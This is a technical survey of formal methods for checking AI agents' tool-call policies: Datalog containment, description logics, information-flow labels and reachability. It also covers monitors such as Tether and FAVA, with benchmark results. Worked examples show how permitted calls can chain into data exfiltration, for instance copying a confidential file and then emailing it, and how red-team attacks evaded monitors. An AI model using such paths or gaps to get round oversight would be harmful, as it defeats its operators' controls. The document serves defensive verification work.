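Ordinary containment compares two policies on databases that initially hold only recorded facts. Uniform containment is stricter because it must also hold when the starting database contains arbitrary derived facts. In *Optimizing Datalog Programs*, Yehoshua Sagiv showed that uniform equivalence is decidable. The test for uniform containment takes each rule of the new policy, replaces the variables in its body with constants, runs the old policy on the resulting facts, and checks that the old policy derives the rule's head. The test always halts because Datalog evaluation does. If every rule passes, the old policy can reproduce any derivation of the new one step by step, so the test is sound for policies without negation.

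It is not complete. Suppose both policies use nested groups but define nesting differently:

```
old:  Inside(x, y) :- PartOf(x, y).
      Inside(x, y) :- PartOf(x, z), Inside(z, y).
new:  Inside(x, y) :- PartOf(x, y).
      Inside(x, y) :- Inside(x, z), Inside(z, y).
```

Given only PartOf facts, both policies find every group that encloses another at any depth, so they always agree. But the test for the last rule starts with only Inside(a, b) and Inside(b, c). The old policy can't derive Inside(a, c) without a PartOf fact, so the test fails. In a real run, the Inside facts would have come from PartOf facts, but the test doesn't account for this. The test succeeds if the policies are swapped.

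The method can also simplify a policy. Arizona State University's *Minimizing Datalog Programs Under Uniform Equivalence* describes Sagiv's procedure, which checks the rules one at a time and deletes each one that the remaining rules uniformly contain. Because it compares each rule only with those not yet deleted, it never deletes both copies of a duplicated rule.

### Functions outside the rules

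FORGE's rules can call external functions, and analyzing a policy that does so depends on what is known about those functions. A verifier can replace a function's results with a new relation of unknown contents, much as a solver can replace a difficult condition with a Boolean variable. If containment holds whatever the relation contains, it also holds for the real function. If containment fails only for contents that the real function never produces, the difference found between the policies is spurious.

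Some of FORGE's functions consult a language model. In one test, a manager asked a personal assistant when its user was free. A rule used a language model to check whether the reply gave reasons for the user's absence. FORGE blocked the first reply because it mentioned doctor's appointments and a dinner with parents. The second reply gave only times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the model could miss a cleverly worded reason, and FORGE would then let the reply through.

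A model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a verifier can treat identical questions in two policies as the same unknown only if the monitor stores and reuses the first answer. If an administrator corrects a spelling mistake in a question, the verifier has to treat the corrected question as a new unknown, and may report that the edited policy permits more than the original.

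Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking policies before deployment for conflicts between allow and deny rules, redundant rules, and the conditions under which a sensitive action is blocked. They describe these analyses as "not always complete for fully recursive policies" and report no experiments with them. Conflicts are decidable for recursive rules without negation or external functions, because a program can add a rule that applies when a call is both allowed and denied, then check whether that rule can ever apply. Redundancy is undecidable even for those rules, so better engineering could not make all the analyses complete. Policy authors can keep edits checkable by limiting recursion to one-column relations such as Tainted and avoiding negation and external functions.

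## Policies over class hierarchies: description logics

A rule that blocks access to one kind of data should also cover subtypes that its author did not know about. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that forbids agents to read protected health information (PHI). Genetic test results are PHI, so the ban should apply to them as soon as a hospital starts storing them. A Cedar rule can test whether a record belongs to a PHI group, but Cedar's analysis covers every possible arrangement of groups, so it cannot use the fact that all genetic test results are PHI.

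Description logics, a family of logics for defining classes and relations, let a verification question include facts about the class hierarchy. Their designers chose the features so that reasoning stays decidable, but the time it takes ranges from polynomial to more than doubly exponential.

### Concepts, roles and terminologies

A concept is a class of things, such as HealthRecord. A role is a relation between two things, such as `resource`, which links a tool call to what it reads. (It has nothing to do with job roles in access control.) An individual is one particular thing, such as the file scan17. Larger concepts combine smaller ones:

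- C ⊓ D contains the things in both C and D.
- C ⊔ D contains the things in at least one of them.
- ¬C contains everything outside C.
- ∃R.C contains the things that have at least one R-link to something in C.
- ∀R.C contains the things whose R-links all lead into C.

The statement C ⊑ D means that everything in C is also in D. A terminology is a finite set of such general statements, and individual facts such as HealthRecord(scan17) are kept separately. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (2025), a design for agents that manage networks, similarly separates static knowledge, available before deployment, from dynamic knowledge, which an agent acquires while it runs.

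A concept D subsumes a concept C under a terminology if C ⊑ D holds in every possible world that satisfies the terminology. If tool calls are things in these worlds, a policy is a concept whose members are the calls it permits. One policy then subsumes another exactly when its concept subsumes the other's.

### Comparing two policies by hand

Suppose a hospital relaxes the ban and lets agents read PHI for clinicians. An administrator later proposes a policy P' for pediatric oncology:

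```
P  = Read ⊓ ∃resource.PHI ⊓ ∃requester.Clinician
P' = Read ⊓ ∃resource.PediatricOncologyRecord
          ⊓ ∃requester.Oncologist
```

The terminology has four statements:

```
1. PediatricOncologyRecord ⊑ HealthRecord
2. HealthRecord ⊑ PHI
3. Oncologist ⊑ ∃worksIn.Ward
4. ∃worksIn.Ward ⊑ Clinician
```

Every call that P' permits is a read of a pediatric oncology record by an oncologist. By statements 1 and 2, the record is PHI. By statement 3, the oncologist works in some ward, and is therefore a clinician by statement 4. The call meets all three conditions of P, so P subsumes P'. The converse fails because the terminology does not make every clinician an oncologist. A witness is a call by a clinician on some other ward to read a blood test.

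Both policies belong to EL, a description logic that has only ⊓, ∃ and a single concept that contains everything. In *Pushing the EL Envelope*, Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005) turn this kind of derivation into an algorithm. For each concept name, the algorithm stores the set of names known to subsume it, and for each role, it stores a list of links between names. It applies rules matching the steps above until they add nothing new. As in Datalog evaluation, the number of possible entries is polynomial, so the algorithm halts in polynomial time. If the expected name never appears, the final sets and links describe a world in which the subsumption fails, so the check is complete.

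Policies with forbid rules can also be checked in polynomial time. The two containment conditions used for database queries apply here too. One requires every call that a new permit rule matches to also match an old permit rule or a new forbid rule. EL has no "or", but it is convex, meaning that a concept contained in a union is contained in at least one member of that union. A program can therefore check the condition by comparing rules in pairs.

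A proof of subsumption also remains valid when new classes are added. Adding a statement to the terminology can only rule out worlds, so whatever held in all of them still holds. If the hospital adds GeneticTestResult ⊑ HealthRecord, P still subsumes P', and a ban on PHI now covers genetic tests. Deleting or changing a statement can invalidate the proof. If the terminology is contradictory, no world satisfies it and every subsumption is trivially true, which makes the proof uninformative, so a verifier should check for contradictions first.

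Another approach is to write the consequences of the hierarchy into the policies, then compare the expanded policies as ordinary queries. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) suggests this for ODRL, a standard language for digital rights, in which permission to play a video implies permission to display it. The policies must be expanded again whenever the hierarchy changes.

### What each addition costs

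The table gives the worst-case cost of reasoning when the terminology may contain any statements of the form C ⊑ D.

| Logic | Features | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| EL | ⊓ and ∃ | polynomial |
| EL++ | also disjoint classes, named individuals, some conditions on numbers and strings, and role chains that imply a single role | polynomial |
| EL with "or" | also ⊔ | EXPTIME-complete |
| ALC | ⊓, ⊔, ¬, ∃ and ∀ | EXPTIME-complete |
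| SHOIQ | also counting, inverse and transitive roles, and named individuals | NEXPTIME-complete |
| SROIQ | also restricted role chains | N2EXPTIME-complete |
| EL with arbitrary inclusions between role chains | see below | undecidable |

The exact complexity classes for SHOIQ and SROIQ apply to the problem of deciding whether a concept can have any members. Subsumption is the complementary problem, since C ⊑ D holds exactly when C ⊓ ¬D can have no members. NEXPTIME and N2EXPTIME are like NP, except that checking a certificate may take exponential time for NEXPTIME and doubly exponential time for N2EXPTIME.

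Reasoning with "or" is slow because a program may have to consider every combination of cases, and a policy can imply an "or" that nobody wrote. If a transfer needs an approver from finance and an approver from legal, then either one approver belongs to both departments or there are at least two approvers. A terminology that can refer to "at least two approvers" can therefore express an "or", and Baader and colleagues prove that adding only this form of counting to EL makes subsumption EXPTIME-complete.

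Conditions on arguments can also introduce a hidden choice. If rules can include both amount ≤ 500 and amount > 500, every amount satisfies one or the other. The same happens with strings if rules can test both prefixes and suffixes, because an address that ends in "g" must begin with some letter of the alphabet. Baader and colleagues show that any such choice makes reasoning with general terminologies EXPTIME-hard.

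SROIQ is the logic behind OWL 2, the web standard for writing terminologies. Kazakov, in *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than SHOIQ*, traces its extra computational complexity to role chains. The statement v₀ ∘ v₀ ⊑ v₁ means that two v₀-links in a row imply a v₁-link. If the next statement is v₁ ∘ v₁ ⊑ v₂, and so on, 20 statements define a link that spans 2²⁰ steps, about a million. An automaton that recognises the chain needs more than a million states. Krötzsch (2011), in a message to a web-standards mailing list, noted that complex chains were rare in real terminologies, so they tended to add little computation.

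### Where role chains make subsumption undecidable

A policy might require that the head of a document's department always be the manager of the document's author. This equates two chains, `department` then `head`, and `author` then `manager`. KL-ONE, an ancestor of today's description logics, allowed such equations. Schmidt-Schauß (1988) proved in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable* that no program can decide subsumption in KL-ONE, even without its counting constructs.

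Each role can be read as a letter and each chain of roles as a word. An equation between two words then lets us replace one of them with the other inside a longer word. Whether a given list of replacements can turn one word into another is a classic undecidable problem, because the word may have to grow to any length before it shrinks to the target.

Baader showed in *Restricted role-value-maps in a description logic with existential restrictions and terminological cycles* that chains remain manageable in EL when they imply a single role. For example, storedIn ∘ partOf ⊑ storedIn means that a file stored in France is also stored in the EU. The algorithm only has to record one more link between two things already on its lists. A chain on the right-hand side would make it create the things in between, which could trigger further statements.

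Richer logics need a further restriction. The statement r ∘ v ∘ r ⊑ v produces chains with equally many r's on both sides of v, the same matching pattern that makes recursive Datalog policies incomparable. SROIQ excludes such statements by requiring an order on the roles, which ensures that a finite automaton can recognise every chain. Any tool schema also declares what type of thing a role leads to. In *Pushing the EL Envelope Further*, Baader, Brandt and Lutz found that combining such declarations with the chains in EL++ keeps subsumption polynomial under a syntactic condition and makes it undecidable without one.

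### A policy language for data protection

Researchers applied description logics to access control well before language models. In 2007 Vladimir Kolovski, James Hendler and Bijan Parsia translated much of XACML, an industrial policy standard, into a description logic so that an existing reasoner could compare policies. KAoS, a policy system for earlier software agents, used a logic with equations between role chains, which make reasoning undecidable. In *Real Time Reasoning in OWL2 for GDPR Compliance* (2020), Bonatti, Ioffredo and colleagues point out that the papers on KAoS do not discuss how it avoids this undecidability.

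Their own language, PL, describes how companies use personal data, so that a program can compare this use with a customer's consent and with parts of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. In one example, a company called BeFit sells a fitness tracker and asks for this consent (with shortened role names):

```
∃purpose.FitnessRecommendation ⊓ ∃data.BiometricData
⊓ ∃processing.Analytics ⊓ ∃recipient.BeFit
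⊓ ∃storage.∃location.EU
```

A simple policy in PL combines class names and intervals of whole numbers using ⊓ and ∃. For example, ∃duration.[1, 5] describes data kept for one to five years. A full policy is a union of simple ones. The terminology may contain only four kinds of statement: one named class is contained in another, two named classes are disjoint, all values of a role belong to a certain class, or a role has at most one value.

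A company complies when the customer's consent subsumes the company's policy. If the terminology places HeartRate under BiometricData and ComputeAvg under Analytics, the consent above lets BeFit compute an average heart rate for fitness advice without asking again.

Subsumption in PL is coNP-complete because policies can contain intervals. A property whose value lies in [0, 1] acts as a true-or-false variable, so a policy with many such properties can encode 3-SAT. Intervals also add a step to the comparison of policies. Suppose a company keeps data for 1 to 10 months, and the customer's consent has two parts, one for 1 to 4 months and one for 5 to 10. Neither part covers the company's policy, but together they do. The checker first splits [1, 10] into [1, 4] and [5, 10], so that each piece lies entirely inside or entirely outside every interval in the consent. It can then compare simple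 policies pair by pair, as in EL.

When a simple policy has several intervals, the pieces multiply, so ten intervals with two pieces each give 1,024 combinations. Bonatti and colleagues prove that checking takes polynomial time if each of the company's simple policies has at most a fixed number of intervals, no matter how many simple policies the company has. In the data-protection policies that motivated PL, that limit is one, because only the storage time is an interval.

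The team tested its checker on policies modelled on those of the telecom company Proximus and the information company Thomson Reuters. A check took 333 microseconds on average over 12,000 Proximus queries and 487 microseconds over 10,000 Thomson Reuters queries. These times exclude preparing each company's policies, which the program did in advance. HermiT, a general OWL reasoner, was roughly ten times slower. But on large artificial policies, HermiT was faster than the specialised checker once a simple policy could contain eight intervals.

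Bonatti, Ioffredo and colleagues explain in *Fast Compliance Checking with General Vocabularies* (2020) that the company checks its policies against the GDPR before deploying them, but checks consent during operation because customers may withdraw it at any moment. They also let the company define data types and purposes in a richer logic. The PL checker passes questions about those definitions to a separate reasoner. The richer logic must be convex, since otherwise it reintroduces the hidden "or" and makes checking coNP-hard even without intervals.

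An agent's monitor could use PL to compare a proposed call with a customer's consent, but only if it gets the call's purpose from a reliable source. A model under an attacker's influence could label any data transfer as fitness advice.

### AgenticRei

AgenticRei, built by Joshi and colleagues, applies class-level rules to each tool call and each message between agents. It extends Rei, an older policy language based on OWL. A component outside the model reduces each call or message to a subject, an action and a resource, then queries RDFox, a reasoning engine, for matching rules. The result is permit, prohibit or deny by default. Exceptions and timeouts also lead to denial.

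RDFox works out all subclass relations when it loads the policy, so each decision is only a lookup. For example, if the terminology places treatment plans under PHI, a ban on reading PHI already applies to them when the first request arrives. In preliminary measurements on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, of which reasoning took less than one.

The rules can also attach obligations to permissions and set priorities between conflicting rules. In one example, an agent may install software on condition that it notifies the head of security by a deadline, which a separate component tracks. In another, an agent with a credential from the compliance office may export data despite a general ban, because the policy ranks the permission above the ban. The prototype only simulates credential verification.

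Before the run, AgenticRei derives consequences of the terminology but proves nothing about the policy as a whole. It does not check whether an edited policy permits more than the old one or whether some rule can never apply, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks such static analysis. The EL method could provide this analysis for permissions and bans that test only named classes. Subsumption cannot determine whether an agent will send the notification, because that depends on later actions.

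Joshi and colleagues argue that a policy author using Cedar would have to list every type of health record or maintain a separate list. This seems overstated, because the application could supply the hierarchy to Cedar as entity data, and the author could then write one rule with `in`. The clearer advantage of a description logic is that a verifier can use the hierarchy as a premise when it compares policies.

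### Departments within organisations

Most description logics describe links between two things at a time, while access rules often involve three. *The Guarded Fragment with Nested Equivalences* (Fiuk, 2026) gives an example in which users need permission to download a document from someone who administers that document. Administrators manage documents in their own department and give permissions only within their own organisation. Every department belongs to one organisation.

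"In the same department" and "in the same organisation" are equivalence relations, because each sorts everything into separate groups. They are nested because two things in the same department are always in the same organisation. Fiuk adds nested equivalence relations to the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic in which a statement about several things must begin with a relation that connects them all.

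The rules imply that nobody can download another organisation's documents. If a user downloads a document, an administrator who manages that document gave the user permission. The administrator belongs to the same department as the document, and therefore to the same organisation. The administrator also belongs to the same organisation as the user, so the user and the document are in the same organisation. A program can prove this automatically by adding a statement that someone has downloaded another organisation's document, then showing that no world satisfies both the rules and this statement.

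Fiuk proves that such questions are decidable when the logic has no equality sign. If a requirement fails, there is always a finite counterexample, such as a company with finitely many users and documents. The worst-case running time is enormous, though. With K nested relations, the problem is complete for time with K + 2 stacked exponentials, or K + 1 if the number of variables is fixed. The download example has two relations and three variables, which gives three exponentials. With no limit on K, no fixed number of exponentials bounds the running time.

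Small changes make the problem undecidable. One is adding equality, even when there is only a single equivalence relation. A rule would need equality to express that Alice is the finance department's only administrator. Another is allowing two equivalence relations that are not nested, such as "same department" and "same project" in a company whose projects cut across departments.

### Unknown facts and default deny

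Description logics use open-world reasoning, which treats a missing fact as unknown. Suppose a log shows that Bob downloaded plan.pdf but contains no permission for him. Under Fiuk's rules, a reasoner infers that some administrator, perhaps one missing from the records, must have given permission, so it reports no violation. A default-deny monitor must refuse when it finds no permission. Datalog avoids this conflict by treating every fact it cannot derive as false.

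For permit rules, a monitor can resolve the conflict by running a call only if the reasoner proves that a permit rule matches, and refusing it otherwise. Requiring proof of a match is unsafe for forbid rules. Suppose agents may read all documents except PHI, and the records describe scan17 only as a document. The reasoner cannot prove that scan17 is PHI, so a monitor that blocks only proven PHI lets the agent read it. A safe monitor allows the read only if the reasoner proves that scan17 is not PHI. Agents then lose access to many harmless documents unless someone declares classes disjoint from PHI and classifies each file.

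AgenticRei denies any action that no rule permits, but it applies a ban only when the engine can derive that the resource belongs to the forbidden class. Joshi and colleagues warn that a type missing from a Cedar list stays unprotected until someone notices. A type that nobody has placed under PHI also stays unprotected if a broader rule permits reading it.

As Gheorghiu describes, XACML can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, so it distinguishes a request that no rule matches from one that a rule forbids. To enforce default deny, the surrounding software must still refuse a call when the result is NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

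In PL, whether an omission is safe depends on whose policy it is in. If a company's policy does not mention where it stores data, the data may go to any country. Consent limited to the EU does not subsume that policy, so the check fails and the company must add the location. But if the customer's consent omits the location, the customer has agreed to storage anywhere.

Open-world reasoning suits comparisons made before the agent runs, when most facts are unknown and the result must hold whatever they turn out to be. But such a proof may not carry over to a monitor that tests rules one at a time. Suppose the old policy has one rule that permits reading drafts and another that permits reading final versions, while the new policy permits reading all records. If the terminology states that every record is a draft or a final version, the old policy subsumes the new one. When a record arrives that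 is not marked as either, the monitor permits reading it under the new policy but refuses under the old one, because it can prove neither condition. The edit has widened access even though the proof was correct. This cannot happen in a convex logic such as EL, where the proof always matches each new permit rule with a single old permit rule or a single new forbid rule.

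## Whether a sequence of permitted calls can carry data to a forbidden place

Comparing two policies shows which single calls each permits, but not whether a sequence of permitted calls can carry confidential data out of the company. That is a reachability problem, which a program can always solve when the number of states is finite. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of files.

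### A search through 16 states

Suppose the office agent works with three files: salaries.csv, report.txt and brochure.pdf. Each is labeled Public or Confidential. The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, also has a label, because the model can include anything it has read in the arguments of a later call. A state consists of these four labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. At the start, only salaries.csv is Confidential.

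Each call is a transition from one state to another:

- read_file(f) makes the context Confidential if f is Confidential, and otherwise changes nothing.
- copy_file(f, g) gives g the label of f, since the old contents of g are gone.
- send_email changes no label. It leaks data if it goes outside example.org while the attachment or the context is Confidential.
- query_hr returns only public directory entries, so it changes nothing.

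The agent's first policy permits all of this except sending salaries.csv outside. Call a state bad if the policy permits a leaking email in it. The starting state is not bad, because the forbid rule covers the only Confidential file. From there, one call can lead to four new states, written here as the labels of the context, salaries.csv, report.txt and brochure.pdf:

```
copy_file("salaries.csv", "report.txt")     P C C P   bad
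copy_file("salaries.csv", "brochure.pdf")   P C P C   bad
read_file("salaries.csv")                   C C P P   bad
copy_file("report.txt", "salaries.csv")     P P P P   not bad
```

In the first of these states, send_email("eve@example.net", "report.txt") completes the leak. In the third, the agent can put a salary in the address itself, for example 85000@example.net. The policy permits every call in both sequences.

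Under this policy, the agent can reach all 16 states. If the administrator also forbids reading salaries.csv and copying from it, the agent can reach only the starting state and the one in which everything is Public. Neither is bad, and every further call leads back to one of them, so the stricter policy is safe for sequences of any length. It also stops the agent from backing up salaries.csv.

### What the search costs

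A search visits each state and each transition once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph. *Agentproof* (2026) uses this kind of search on agent workflows that software frameworks already store as explicit graphs. It checks graphs of 5,000 nodes in under a second and returns a path as a witness when a check fails.

The graph of labels is much larger, because each additional file doubles the number of states. With 30 files and the context, there are 2³¹ states, about two billion. The policy and the tools define this graph without listing every state, as in the Boolean transition systems of *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations* (2016). These systems consist of true-or-false variables, a condition for starting states, and a formula that relates the variables before and after a step.

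For compact descriptions, reachability is PSPACE-complete. A program can decide it in polynomial memory by repeatedly splitting the path in half. To check whether a path of at most 2ᵏ steps leads from s to t, the program tries every possible middle state m. For each m, it checks for a path of at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps from s to m, then reuses the same memory to check for one from m to t. With n Boolean variables, the recursion is about n levels deep and stores a few n-bit states per level, so about n² bits are enough, although the running time may be very long.

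The problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, because the variables can record a computer's memory and each call can run one step of its program. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this holds even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). With one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard, but its exact complexity was still unknown in February 2026. *Reachability in Cooperating Systems with Architectural Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (2013) proves that the problem is just as hard in the worst case when the components form a line or a star, such as one coordinating agent surrounded by helpers.

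The problem is hard only when a call's permission depends on the state, for example "only after approval". If permission depends only on a call's arguments, as in the first policy, a far smaller search is enough. It uses a graph with an arrow from f to g if the policy permits copying f to g, and from f to the context if the policy permits reading f. A leak is possible exactly when a path leads from a Confidential file to something the policy lets the agent send outside. The agent can make the calls along a shortest such path in order without overwriting the data on the way. For 30 files, this graph has 31 nodes instead of two billion.

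### Letting labels only rise

When permission does depend on the state, a common approximation ignores every effect that would make a fact false. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (Hoffmann, 2011) describes this approximation for automated planning, where each action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. The approximation empties the last list. Applied to agents, it means that once a file is Confidential, it stays Confidential.

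The check starts with the set of facts that hold in the starting state and repeatedly adds the effects of every call whose preconditions are already in the set. It stops when the set describes a leak or when a round adds nothing new. As with Datalog evaluation, the number of possible facts limits the number of rounds, so the check runs in polynomial time.

The approximation is sound because its set always includes every fact that could hold in a real run, so if a real sequence leaks data, the approximation allows the same calls and the same leak. This argument requires that no precondition depend on the absence of a fact. A rule such as "send report.txt only if it is Public" therefore needs its own fact, "report.txt is Public", which stays in the set once added. A check that stored only the file's highest label would treat the email as blocked as soon as that label rose, and could miss anything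 the email makes possible in a run where the file becomes Public again.

The approximation can raise a false alarm when public content overwrites a confidential file. Suppose report.txt is labeled Confidential and a policy permits only two calls. The agent may copy the public file brochure.pdf over report.txt, and only then may it email report.txt to anyone. No real run leaks confidential data, because report.txt contains only the brochure when the agent can email it. The approximation keeps the Confidential label after the copy, so it reports a leak.

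A program can filter out some false alarms by replaying the suspicious sequence with the exact label changes. If the replay leaks, the sequence is a real witness. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) does something similar for agent skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Its tool, KnotScryer, finds a path to a forbidden destination, puts a synthetic marker on the data at the start, and follows the marker along the path. If a sanitising step or an authorisation check stops the marker, the path is not a violation. KnotScryer then uses a language model to assess whether one plausible task could include the whole path, and can downgrade paths that look implausible. An attacker's path may look implausible too, so a downgrade is not evidence that a policy is safe.

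Some runtime monitors also use rising labels. FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) combines the context's label with the label of every message the model reads. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a model's output has to carry the labels of everything the model read, so eventually every piece of data carries every label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems and measured how much usefulness the systems lost this way. The number of components and the allocation of tools made a large difference, but better design alone could not prevent the loss. They conclude that such systems also need declassification, which means deliberately lowering a label under controlled conditions.

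### Tether: labels that follow the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run shell commands. Its running example has the same leak as the office agent. An agent uploads a harmless report to api.github.com, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a policy based only on the command must treat them alike, but Tether allows the first upload and denies the second.

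Its labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. For example, the join of Public and Secret is Secret. The policy in the experiments uses eight labels, each pairing a confidentiality level (Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret) with an integrity level (Trusted < Untrusted). a ⊑ b means that a is at most as restrictive as b.

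A state has three parts: the label T of the agent's context, the agent's privilege level (User or Admin), and a map σ that gives a label to each attribute of each resource. Resources include files and network hosts, and attributes include a file's content, location and size. Eleven abstract actions change the state:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| read, recvNet | T becomes the join of T and the label of the data read |
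| write | the attribute's label becomes the join of its old label and T |
| copy, downloadNet | the destination's content gets the source's label, joined with its folder's location label |
| concatenate | the same, with the labels of all sources joined |
| create | the new content gets label T; its other attributes also get the labels of the folder and the sources |
| delete | all the resource's labels return to the lowest label |
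| sendNet, uploadNet | no label changes |
| escalatePrivilege | the privilege level changes |

Copying replaces the destination's old label, so Tether avoids the false alarm about overwritten files. Copying also leaves T unchanged, because the data goes directly from one file to the other without passing through the model.

*From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) warns that replacing labels naively can leak data implicitly. Suppose an agent reads salaries.csv and then copies brochure.pdf over report.txt only if the chief executive earns more than a million. Both brochure.pdf and report.txt are Public, but the contents of report.txt now reveal something about the salary. Tether's copy rule does not raise the label of report.txt. The policy from the experiments still blocks the agent from uploading the file to outside hosts, because its upload rule tests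 T as well as the file's label. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that watches one run at a time can't rule out such implicit flows in general.

A Tether rule names an action, a condition, and the decisions to allow or deny. The conditions compare labels or test whether a resource is in a list, and can use "and", "or" and "not". A simplified rule for uploads is

on uploadNet(src, dest): allow if T ⊔ σ(src, content) ⊑ Public, otherwise deny.

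As in Cedar, denials override permissions, but the policy in the experiments allows any action that no rule matches. A policy can also require another policy, in which case both must allow the action. It can instead grant another policy, which matters only when no local rule matches. Machine-checked proofs in Lean show that no local rule or grant can bypass a required policy, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

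The upload rule covers any number of intermediate copies because each copy passes the label on. FORGE's recursive taint rules do the same. Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls, stores only a log of events and has no recursion, so its policy needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. For three copy-like actions and chains of up to five steps, the formula of Sistla and colleagues gives 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 patterns, none of which covers a chain of six copies.

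### Proving that a Tether policy never reaches a bad state

Tether can also check a policy before the agent runs. The author supplies a policy, a starting state or a condition on starting states, and a description of the bad states. The claim to prove is that no finite sequence of actions run under the policy ends in a bad state.

A language model tries to write a Lean proof of this claim by induction on the length of the sequence. Take the requirement that Secret data never enters the agent's context. The proof has two parts:

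1. At the start, the confidentiality level of T is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
2. Only read and recvNet can change T. The policy permits them only for data that is at most Sensitive, and the join of two such levels is also at most Sensitive.

So T stays at most Sensitive after any number of actions, with any number of files. Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false proof.

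Often the requirement is too weak to prove by itself. Suppose the policy permits copying brochure.pdf to report.txt, and the requirement is that report.txt never becomes Confidential. Even if report.txt is Public before the copy, brochure.pdf might be Confidential, and copying it would then make report.txt Confidential too. The proof must show the stronger claim that neither file ever becomes Confidential, and finding such a claim can be difficult.

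If the model finds no proof, it proposes a sequence of actions that leads to a bad state, and Lean checks that the sequence does. If the search budget runs out before the model finds such a counterexample, the result is "unknown". A failed proof attempt doesn't establish that a counterexample exists, since the model may have missed a valid proof, although Sistla and colleagues write that one exists whenever the proof does not succeed.

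For a fixed list of resources, an exhaustive search would always give an answer, because the number of states is finite. But with ten files and the context each carrying one of eight labels, and two privilege levels, there are 2 × 8¹¹ states, or about 17 billion. The paper suggests SMT solvers or graph search as alternatives to the language model.

The team proved that its 24-rule experimental policy meets seven requirements. One is that Secret data can reach only local hosts, and Sensitive data can reach only local hosts and the application's own services. Another is that the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after reading Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data.

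### Inferring what a shell command does

These proofs concern abstract actions, but the agent issues shell commands. A single command may run a Python script that opens dozens of files, so a command's text does not reliably show what it will do. Tether therefore runs the command first and then decides whether to keep its effects.

The Isolate component runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, so changes do not reach the real files. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open, read or write something. Network requests go to a local proxy, which holds them until Tether has checked them. If the policy allows every inferred action, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

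Isolate translates system calls into abstract actions by tracking which files each process has read. When a process writes a file, Isolate records a copy if the process has read one file, and a concatenation if it has read several. When a process prints output, Isolate records that the agent has read every file the process has read, since the output enters the agent's context. This over-approximates data flow, because a script may read one file and write unrelated data to another.

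The monitor could still miss a real flow if it misses a system call. To look for such gaps, the team generated random chains of file operations, ran them through many mechanisms, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. It also had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack the monitor in ten tasks. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names. These tests make further gaps less likely, but nobody has proved Isolate correct.

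### Results on coding agents

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks in production-like environments. In some runs, the agent also pursues a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode in Claude Code, where a language model reviews commands. One version of Auto Mode also received Tether's policy as text.

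| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

Tether caught every attack in the table, but on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files, often by commands such as `grep -r`, which opens every file in a folder whether or not the agent uses its contents.

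The table includes only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and had a meaning that Tether models. Among the other runs that the team could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content. For example, no rule about data flows can catch harmful code written into a file that the agent is allowed to edit. A stricter policy that stops background processes and database access would intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but it would also block harmless uses of them.

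The team also refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on unfamiliar tasks. They set the labels and allowed hosts for each task from the description of the main task, without using the harmful side task.

### FAVA: paths in the graph of one session

Before every action with an outside effect, FAVA (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses the Z3 solver to check a finite graph of what has happened so far and what the agent proposes to do next. A language model extracts data sources, actions, destinations and conditions from the task description. An ordinary program builds the graph from these, adding nodes and edges for tool calls observed during the run.

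Let H(v, ℓ) mean that node v carries label ℓ. This is true if v introduces the label itself or if any node with an edge to v carries it, unless a trusted sanitiser at v removes it. Let A(v, c) mean that v has permission c. A rule against sending secrets then becomes

for every node v, not (H(v, secret) and A(v, net:send)).

For the office agent, the secret label passes from salaries.csv through the copy to report.txt and on to the email. Sending the email requires network permission, so the constraints have no solution, and FAVA returns the path as a counterexample. Ordinary path search would find the same violation on a fixed graph, but the solver can also combine these rules with conditions such as "commit only after the tests have passed" and minimise optional permissions.

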